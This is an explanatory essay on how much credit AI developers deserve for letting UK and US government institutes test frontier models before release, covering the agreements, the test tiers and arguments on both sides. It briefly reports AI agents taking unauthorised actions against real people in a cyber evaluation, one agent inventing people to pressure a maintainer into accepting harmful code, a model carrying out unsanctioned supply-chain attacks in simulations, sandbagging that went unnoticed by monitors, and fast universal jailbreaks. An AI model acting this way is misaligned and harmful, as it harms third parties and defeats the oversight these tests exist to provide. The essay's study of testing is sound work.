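# Crediting AI developers for voluntary pre-deployment testing by government institutes

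## What the agreements are and how a test works

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its public release. Developers do most of it themselves. Since 2023, some have also let government specialists, chiefly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine new models early. Developers give this access under voluntary agreements, which no law requires them to enter.

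The models tested are the most capable general-purpose systems, which policy documents call "frontier AI". Governments worry that such a system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or that it could act in ways its makers do not control. A developer that lets outsiders test a model may lower those risks. Observers disagree about how much credit the developer deserves for that, and much of the disagreement depends on what the agreements contain and what happens during a test.

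### The two institutes

The British institute came first, launching as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. It grew out of an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce and belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers argued that the state should do this work because most evaluation of advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody outside could verify the results, and because tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

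The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. According to UKAuthority, DSIT said the change reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

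The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, after the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and changed its mandate, but kept it in NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not list loss of human control over AI systems, which is one of the four testing priorities in the British founding paper. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by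 foreign governments.

The centre now has a third name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's page about the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre signed its agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under its two earlier names.

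The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### From pledges to signed agreements

Promises of access predate both institutes. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government access to their models for research and security purposes, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made a more specific commitment to give the new institute access to their latest models before release, according to *Safety first?*, a 2024 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute.

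The summit brought in more governments and companies, but with looser wording. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of 2 November, names ten countries, the European Union, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and agreed that the risks of new models should be assessed before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests, while governments acknowledged a growing role in making sure that external evaluations happen. In its press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from letting companies alone judge whether their models are safe.

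That was a real change of principle, but a weak commitment. The statement does not specify which models it covers or set a deadline, terms of access or a penalty, so a listed company could have shared nothing without breaking it.

Britain's AI Security Institute had nevertheless begun testing models before deployment by 5 February 2024, according to a progress report listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*. On 2 April the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access. In May the British institute reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing, without naming them in that passage.

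The US agreements came on 29 August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* summarises what they cover:

- access for the institute to major new models from each company, before and after public release;
- joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and on how to reduce those risks;
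- feedback from the institute to the companies on possible safety improvements, prepared in close collaboration with the British institute.

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intentions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes both companies' agreements as not legally binding. They still went beyond the companies' earlier promises. FedScoop noted at the time that 16 companies had already accepted the Biden administration's general safety commitments, but only these two agreements provided for the government to review the models.

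The two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated the original US terms to fit the new administration's priorities. It also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month.

### A test from start to finish

Britain's AI Security Institute described its procedure in some detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), which covers the institute's first year. Parts of that account describe a pilot or an aim, so actual tests may have been shorter or shallower than the procedure below. Much less is public about the American procedure.

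The AI Safety Institute cannot test every model. It said that it picks those most likely to have harmful capabilities, judging this partly by how much computation went into training and partly by how accessible the model will be (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In practice, it has picked models likely to match or beat the best existing ones.

Time is short once a model arrives, so the staff prepare the tests as far as they can beforehand. They design the experiments, review them, and approve a draft of the report with the results left blank. Because a score on a new model would mean little without baselines, they also run the same tests on models that are already public and compare scores with those of human experts or novices.

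A developer normally trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further safeguards to stop the released model from helping with harmful ones. The institute wants the developer to hand over both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the trained refusals. It also wants to be able to switch the remaining safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular kind of task.

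Testers learn different things from the public version and the version without safeguards. If a tester asks the public version how to grow a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, the tester learns only that the safeguards blocked that one request. The tester still doesn't know whether the model has the knowledge and would give it to somebody who found a way past the refusal. Only testing the version without safeguards can show that. But testing that version alone would not show how well the released product resists attack.

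Developers do not always supply everything on this list. NIST wrote in its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Some developers have gone further, and in September 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work.

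Timing also complicates the handover, because a developer may still be changing the model shortly before launch. The British institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" that closely resembles the final model, but in 2024 it had no settled way to define how similar the two must be.

**Running the tests.** The institute sorts its tests into three tiers, and worrying results in a quick test trigger a slower one.

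| Tier | When testers use it | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | To spot possible concerns quickly | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | When a light test suggests a relevant jump in capability | Hand-tuned prompting, new methods of attack, some work by outside experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | After a large jump or a worrying standard test | Full expert probing, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

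A model that triggered every tier of testing could therefore occupy the testers for more than a month. The agreements' public terms don't guarantee them that much time. If the developer launches sooner, the deepest tests happen after release or not at all. The institute has named tight timelines as a key challenge. It also left open whether a light test might miss a danger that a deeper test would catch, in which case the deeper test would never start.

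The subjects of the tests have changed little since early 2024. In *biology and chemistry*, testers ask the model expert-written questions, some of them open-ended, and a second AI model grades the answers against an expert's marking guide. On one early set of 101 microbiology questions, accuracy across a group of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Testers can also run an uplift study, in which people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with the model and some with only existing tools such as internet search. The difference between the two groups' results measures how much the model helps.

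In *cybersecurity* tests, the model must use software tools to break into a prepared computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Success is easy to score because the model either finds the flag or does not. In *autonomy* tests, the model works on longer tasks without help, and testers look for actions that could limit human oversight. To test *safeguards*, specialists try to make the protected version of the model comply with requests it should refuse. The British institute has also studied *societal impacts*, such as how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs.

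All these results give a lower limit on what a model can do, because a better prompt or better tools may draw out an ability that the testers missed. In 2024 the institute acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker could.

During this stage, the institute gives each company and each exercise a code name and restricts information to the staff who need it, since an unreleased model is commercially valuable. It also asks developers to guarantee that they will not log the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could, deliberately or by accident, train its next model to do well on them.

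The tests also carry some risk. In 2026 the British institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test environment.

The institute aims to give the developer its results before the launch, and it seeks regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during the test. The useful part of a report may be specific, such as a phrasing that reliably defeats a safeguard. In one case that CyberScoop described in 2025, Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture in response to a severe flaw. The institute does not share its full methods with the developer, and in 2024 it was still working out how to disclose findings that bear on national security. It also gives no warranty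 that its feedback is accurate.

Findings also reach the government. CAISI draws on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and evaluators from across government may take part in its tests. CAISI's 2025 mandate included leading unclassified evaluations, and the agreements announced in 2026 also allow testing in classified environments.

After a test, the developer decides whether to release the model. It may fix a problem, add a safeguard, postpone the launch, or release the model unchanged. NIST says the American agreements encourage "voluntary product improvements". A completed test is not a certificate, and the British institute has said since its founding that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

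### What outsiders can see, and who can stop a launch

The signatories of the US agreements are public, and so are the general terms, which cover access before and after release, joint research and feedback. The texts of the 2024 memoranda do not appear to be public. NIST's announcement of them does not include a minimum testing period, a list of the versions a company must supply, or a procedure for handling a serious finding. The British institute publishes some of its results but keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests.

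Even the list of tested models is incomplete. In January 2026 a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that Google DeepMind had given the British institute early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. The White House completed a separate voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

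Developers are hard to compare because the access they give can differ. One may let a government institute test a model without safeguards for a month, while another provides only the public version for three days. Both can truthfully announce that a government institute tested their model before launch. Giving them equal credit rewards the announcement, regardless of how much access they gave.

The British institute could not delay a release under the original agreements. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator and will hold no responsibility for release decisions. The published summary of the American institute's 2024 memoranda mentions no power to delay. The American institute might have asked companies to wait for results in an unpublished clause, but the memoranda are non-binding, so a company could decline. Both institutes could only try to persuade developers, though a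 developer with reason to listen might well postpone a launch after a bad result. The US government did restrict access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but it did so through export controls, a legal power separate from these agreements.

Developers can also refuse earlier, by not sharing the model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations did get access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had bypassed the British institute before launching a major model.

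### Risk reduction and counterfactual credit

A fire inspection can illustrate the difference between the value of a test and the credit for allowing it. Suppose a landlord converts an old mill into flats and invites the fire brigade to inspect it before the tenants move in, though no rule requires this. The chance of a serious fire in the first year is 1%. The firefighters find a dead alarm and a blocked stairwell, the landlord fixes both, and the chance falls to 0.6%. The risk reduction is 0.4 percentage points, or 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

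The landlord gets credit for only 10 of the 40 basis points, because counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without his choice. He had already booked an electrician for the following week, who would have found the dead alarm but not the blocked stairwell. Repairing the alarm alone would have brought the chance to 0.7 in 100, compared with 0.6 after the brigade's visit. If his insurer had been about to demand that visit anyway, his credit would be close to zero, however useful the visit.

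The institutes' tests are voluntary, and they are separate from testing by the developer's own staff or by private evaluators it hires. Under the original agreements, the institutes cannot block a model's release. If a test finds a problem and the developer releases the model without fixing it, the test has not made the model any safer.

Other landlords on the street may copy the one who invited the inspection, and the brigade will know his building's layout if there is ever a fire. He deserves credit for these gains to the extent that his invitation caused them. The brigade can claim the same gains, since there would have been no inspection without it, so adding the two claims together would count the benefit twice. Fire brigades can estimate the chance of a fire from long records of past ones, but nobody has such a record for catastrophes caused by AI models. Both numbers in the subtraction,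 the risk with the test and the risk without it, therefore have to come from judgement.

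## The view that testing deserves substantial credit

People who would give developers substantial credit think government testers find dangers the developer would have missed, early enough for the developer to act on them. Computer Weekly quotes Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, as saying the aim is to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that tests by both institutes have already led to such fixes. They also expect some benefit before testing begins, because a company that knows outsiders will test its models has a reason to build better safeguards from the start.

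Anthropic has even asked for a legal duty to undergo tests. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by the company's chief executive, compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for compulsory testing by a government agency or government-authorised private bodies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposals under the same title, argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough because models are improving so fast. Anthropic presumably believes the tests work, and it may also want its competitors to share a burden that only volunteers now carry.

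OpenAI claims a narrower benefit. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra cites internal and external jailbreak testing as one reason to think the model is more robust than its predecessors. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model past its safeguards. The overview does not name the external testers.

These statements give reasons for testing but no figure for how much it lowers risk. The reasons amount to four arguments, each of which depends on a premise that could be false.

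### Secret knowledge of weapons and cyber threats

A tester has to know which details matter to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and governments keep many of those details secret. The British institute's founders used this point to argue for state testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises a similar proposal by Merlin Stein and colleagues, who want public auditors with security clearances to run the tests for critical risks.

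Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons makes their risks "challenging for a private company acting alone". In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Together they built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and announced it in August 2025 (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*). According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators and then checked how the classifier labeled invented prompts. The classifier reached 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now runs it on real conversations.

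The classifier is good evidence that government knowledge can improve a safeguard. But the NNSA is neither CAISI nor UK AISI, and Anthropic began working with it four months before signing its agreement with the American institute. A developer can evidently get nuclear expertise from the government without going through the institutes, so the classifier is weak evidence of the value of their agreements.

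The argument holds only if secret knowledge changes the result of a test. One could check this directly by giving the same model to two teams, one with security clearances and one with only published material. If both teams flagged the same answers as dangerous, the secret knowledge would have added nothing. Outsiders are unlikely to see such a comparison, since the findings would be secret too.

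The premise looks weaker for cyber attacks, where much of the expertise is outside government. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI relied on public and private benchmarks and on expert-led attacks against a hardened browser and operating system, and its account mentions no government contribution. Intelligence agencies may still know which systems hostile states are targeting, but a developer doesn't need their help to discover that its model is highly capable at hacking.

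### A tester with nothing to sell

A developer that earns money by releasing a model also judges whether the model is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues describe how managers with a launch date can press the safety team to test less or sign off early. They compare this to Boeing, which by the time of the 737 MAX was itself certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, and in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management.

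Hiring a private evaluator does not fully solve this, because the evaluator may want to be hired again. Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting. A government institute has no such fee to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute lists £66 million a year in funding on its website, and the government founded it to provide evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

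A government institute still needs companies to give it access to their models. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for this access, and an institute that publishes harsh findings might not be invited to the next test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that evaluators can have political or ideological conflicts of interest, which are harder to spot than financial ones. A minister who is seeking AI investment has a motive to favor developers even if he owns no shares in them.

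In a recent case, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute emphasised different things about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's overview, published on 3 September 2026, describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor and better at respecting security boundaries. On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services on which the real target relies. Both statements can be true, because the tests were different. The contrast does not prove that commercial motive shaped OpenAI's account, since the same overview discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The institute investigated a question whose answer was bad for the product and published the result, though the model had by then been public for more than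 three weeks.

This argument holds only if independent testers find problems that the developer's own staff would have missed or played down. The best evidence against it would be company records showing that internal safety teams had already written down and acted on everything in the institutes' reports on a dozen models. In that case, the institutes' independence would reassure the public without lowering the risk.

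### One tester, several developers

An institute with access to several developers' models can try the same attack on all of them and tell a developer when its defences are unusually weak. Developers know their own models best, and some claim that this lets them draw out more of a model's abilities than an outsider could, but they know much less about their rivals' models.

Models differ widely in how well they resist attack. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after tests of more than 30 systems, describes attacks on two leading models released six months apart. Staff tried to find a universal jailbreak for each model, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in this case about biology. This took 10 minutes with a publicly known technique for the earlier model, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required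 a new attack. Some other recent models were still vulnerable to basic methods, so age does not explain all of the variation.

More capable models were not reliably better defended either. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If so, a developer whose safeguards fail in 10 minutes can learn from the comparison that much stronger protection is possible, because a competitor has already achieved it.

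Comparisons of dangerous abilities need more care. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes the institute's test of models on a simulated attack on a company network. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance.

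The benefit also depends on the institute sharing its comparisons. Its trends report does not name the two models in the jailbreak tests and says it is not meant to compare specific models or developers. Customers therefore cannot use it to avoid the weaker product, and any pressure to improve has to come through private conversations. The argument would be much weaker if, in a few cases, a developer learned privately that its safeguards were far behind and its next model was jailbroken just as quickly.

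It is also the argument that applies least to a developer acting alone. When the first company shares a model, the institute can compare it only with models already on the market. Brundage and colleagues note that the full benefit requires wide participation.

### Repairs before release

Software engineers have long believed that a fault costs more to fix the later they find it. Participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that, on large projects, a fault found after delivery cost more than 100 times as much to fix as one found early, although the data behind those figures are not available. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested this belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort that late repairs took. All the projects used the same development method, which limits how far the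 result generalises. The result is still a good reason not to base the case for early testing on saving engineers' time.

A better argument is that repairing a flaw before launch spares the public any period of exposure to it. Menzies and colleagues measured the work of repair but left out any harm to users before the repair was made. If a released model can be prompted to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, anyone can get that explanation until the developer fixes the flaw, and nobody can take it back afterwards.

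Finding a dangerous ability before release is most valuable when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards within days or hours. If it publishes the weights, other people can keep copies that the company cannot repair, and the AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply disable the safeguards on such "open-weight" models. Withholding the weights may therefore be the only remedy that works.

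Finding problems early helps only if the developer is willing to wait while it fixes them. OpenAI says that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections, so a leading company will sometimes accept a delay. OpenAI does not attribute this one to a government test.

This argument assumes that somebody would have exploited the flaw before the developer found and fixed it. If records from after launch showed that developers and friendly researchers usually found and fixed such flaws before anyone misused them, testing before release would prevent little harm. The same would be true if attackers quickly replaced each jailbreak with another. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its trends report, so fixing one does not make a model secure. But fixes can increase the expert time an attack takes from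 minutes to hours, which would put it out of reach for some would-be attackers.

### What a clean test is worth

Many tests will find nothing alarming, but a clean result can still be informative, so crediting a developer for one is less odd than it may seem. Invented numbers can illustrate this.

A clean test result means little unless the reader knows how good the test was. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 new models could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and that a test catches 7 of them and raises no false alarms about the other 90. Of the 93 models with a clean result, 3 are dangerous, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous has fallen from 10% to about 3.2%. A hurried test that caught only 2 of the 10 would leave 8 dangerous models among 98, or about 8.2%.

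A clean result does not make a model safer. Testing reduces risk only through the 7 models that failed, provided their developers fix them or hold them back. But a developer that agrees to a test doesn't know whether its model will pass. On this view, it deserves credit for the chance that the test would find a problem, whether or not it did.

The developer has usually run its own tests already, and the AI Safety Institute described its work as a "secondary check". If the developer's tests caught the 7, the institute receives 93 models, of which 3 are dangerous. If the institute's test is equally good and has unrelated blind spots, it will catch about 2 of those 3, and the chance that a model passing both tests is dangerous will drop to about 1%. If the institute asks the same questions as the developer, it will catch none, and the chance will stay at 3.2%. Secret knowledge would matter most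 here, because it lets the institute ask different questions.

Nobody knows the true detection rate, and it could be well below 70%. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists the conditions under which failed tasks show that a model lacks an ability. The testers must have thought of the ways people could misuse the model, and must be about as inventive as its eventual users. Their tasks must fairly represent the real ones. Extra training must reliably bring out whatever the model can do, and the model must not gain the ability after release.

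The number of times each task is run also matters. According to the institute's trends report, staff normally ran each task 10 times per model. Ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. A model that succeeds one time in ten could easily fail all ten runs, yet an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. As of December 2025, the institute had not caught a model doing this unprompted. OpenAI has since reported that Astra can underperform when testers instruct it to, without its monitors noticing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot, on their own, give the assurance that a high-stakes release needs. This is a fair objection to treating a clean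 test as proof of safety, but a weaker one to giving some credit, since even an imperfect test can lower the estimate from 10% to 3%.

Clean results on dangerous abilities will become rarer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would eventually have to stop arguing that their models were too weak to do serious harm, and OpenAI reached that point in cybersecurity with Astra. Testers of such a model have to ask whether its safeguards will hold, and the institute's trends report contains no clean results on that question.

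## The view that testing deserves little credit

Few critics call the institutes' tests worthless. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee call the AI Security Institute's work "invaluable" but list ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. They write that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

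Several modest weaknesses in testing can greatly reduce the credit it deserves, because their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 80% of their dangerous models for testing, the institute finds the danger in 60% of those, the developers repair 80% of what it finds, and their own staff would have missed half of the repaired flaws. Testing then makes a difference to about 19% of dangerous models, the product of the four figures. For a developer that submitted its model and repaired what the institute found, the figure rises to 30%, because only the other two percentages apply.

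### The developer decides what to submit

In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not given the British government's institute the early access it had requested to their latest models. The government institute reported "real engagement" that month, which could also be true, since a company can meet regularly with testers and share one model but withhold the next.

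Access then improved. Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that the institute had evaluated all the core recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September Anthropic had declined testing a second time and OpenAI was reportedly considering doing the same.

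The share of models tested can also mislead, because a developer can withhold the ones that worry it most. If it submits eight of its ten models and withholds the two most dangerous, the institute will have tested 80% of the models but may have missed most of the risk.

The timing of Anthropic's first refusal invites this suspicion. A few weeks earlier, the British institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people who urged a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

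Other explanations are more innocent. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the episode, and it was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. The second explanation is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the British institute test it.

Refusing testing can bring a developer bad publicity. Anthropic had a record of sharing its models, so journalists treated a single refusal as news. But they learned of it from unnamed people, and ministers do not comment on which models the institute is testing, so a developer whose refusal never leaked would avoid that publicity.

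Developers also have some say over the tests. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually grant outsiders non-public access under individual contracts with confidential terms, and can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators publish. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. That complaint applies less to the government institutes, which write their own tests, but they still need the developer to supply the right version of the model in time.

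### Short windows and changing versions

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, raised two cases at the July hearing. The British institute had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the testing window was compressed. It also could not verify that the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked.

The Decoder reports that the institute's staff developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from checking how well the last update worked.

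The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned in 2024 of a similar "bait-and-switch" problem, in which evaluators test one version of a model and the public gets another. Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. OpenAI's case need not involve bad faith, since a developer that responds to a test has to change the model or its safeguards. The more it fixes, the less the released version resembles the one the institute tested, and somebody needs time to test the new version.

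Brundage and colleagues describe most outside assessments as one-off snapshots, and companies often update their systems after release without letting evaluators test them again. A developer that earns credit for a test in March may be running a noticeably different product in June.

Narayan disputed Maynard's account. He said the institute had conducted a "pretty full set of evaluations" on the models, and he offered to send the committee further details. He also insisted that Britain gets its first look "well before deployment". The institute may test the models' capabilities that early and still have too little time to check the final safeguards, which developers often finish last.

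A better answer to this view is that some testing no longer depends on a single period of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work on safeguards against biological misuse that began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The British testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. People who have spent three months on a system can learn more from a few days with the final version than newcomers could.

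OpenAI concludes that such continuing work can yield more than one-off pre-launch tests do. This is a good reason to give a developer less credit for the single short test that a launch announcement may describe than for a long collaboration.

### What testers can see

Early in 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders could not properly audit a model through its inputs and outputs alone. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send the model prompts and read its replies. "White-box" access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, whereas a black-box tester has to find them by trial and error. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the developer had built the model, so that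 they would know where to look for problems.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found the same limits in practice that year. Evaluators usually had to send prompts through an application programming interface (API), the connection that ordinary software developers use, without seeing the training data. The Institute argued that without this data, evaluators can hardly judge whether a model might have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test. They also cannot rule out that the developer trained the model on the test questions, which would make its score meaningless.

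Access has since become much deeper, at least for the British institute. OpenAI says it provided:

- versions of its models with some trained refusals removed;
- prototypes of its safeguards, and the internal policy that defines biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger;
- the ability to switch off particular protections, so that testers could attack the others separately.

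OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, internal security information, and data from its classifiers, according to Ticong.

So the black-box objection no longer applies to the best tests. It still applies to most private evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that they mostly get black-box access, often no more than an ordinary user has. OpenAI's list also omits the weights and the training data, which were part of what Casper and colleagues asked for.

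Testers with deeper access find more flaws, but attackers are less likely to exploit the average one. OpenAI notes that its help allowed the British institute to find some failures that malicious users, who have no such help, would struggle to find. Critics can therefore give less credit for a shallow test because it misses flaws, or for a deep test because some of the flaws it finds matter less, but they cannot apply both objections in full to the same test.

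Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm inside the company that built it, before any release, and that outside assessments pay little attention to a company's security, management or safety culture. Giving testers full access to the model would not answer this complaint. If staff are already using a dangerous model to write code or run experiments, a test in the last weeks before launch comes late. MPs listed weak controls on this internal use among their ten gaps.

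### No power to act on the result

The Ada Lovelace Institute does not consider AI testing meaningful unless the tester can refuse approval, as a drug regulator can. That power gives drug companies a reason to meet the regulator's standards, and the British AI institute does not have it.

The view that testing deserves little credit goes too far. The power to block a release matters only when a developer would otherwise ignore a warning, and developers have fixed many flaws without being forced to. OpenAI, for instance, received more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the British institute in 2025 and changed its products, enforcement and classifiers in response. But the public record is biased towards such cases, because companies like to announce fixes and have little reason to disclose warnings they overruled.

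A subtler objection is that voluntary access may fail when it is badly needed. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 essay addressed to the new British government, points out that the institute gives companies a useful free service. Its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos emphasised the model's growing abilities as much as its risks, and a company may not mind that sort of publicity. Companies may welcome the findings less as models become more dangerous. A written warning could also help somebody sue the developer for negligence, so its lawyers might prefer that it not receive one.

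Fear of lawsuits could lead companies to submit fewer models for testing but act on a larger share of the findings, though nobody has measured either effect. A developer that ignores a warning leaves evidence against itself, so its lawyers have a reason to press for a repair.

Narayan conceded at the hearing that Britain cannot stop a release. He added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, and should prepare its defences instead of counting on containment. This is a sensible case for stronger defences, but it is a poor argument against a power to delay releases. If the most capable model comes from an American company, holding it back for three months would give banks and hospitals that much longer to repair their systems, even if a Chinese model later caught up.

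In the United States, the objection has partly reversed. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that testing there is now voluntary "in name only". Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it could not launch the model broadly until officials approved in July. Conner thinks the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer.

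If Conner is right, an American test can lower risk more than the 2024 agreements suggested, because officials can use legal or informal power to hold back a model that worries them. But that power can also reduce the credit a developer deserves for submitting its model. Counterfactual credit depends on the developer's choice, and a company that submits its model for fear of export controls has made much less of a choice than one that volunteers.

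### Flaws the developer would have found anyway

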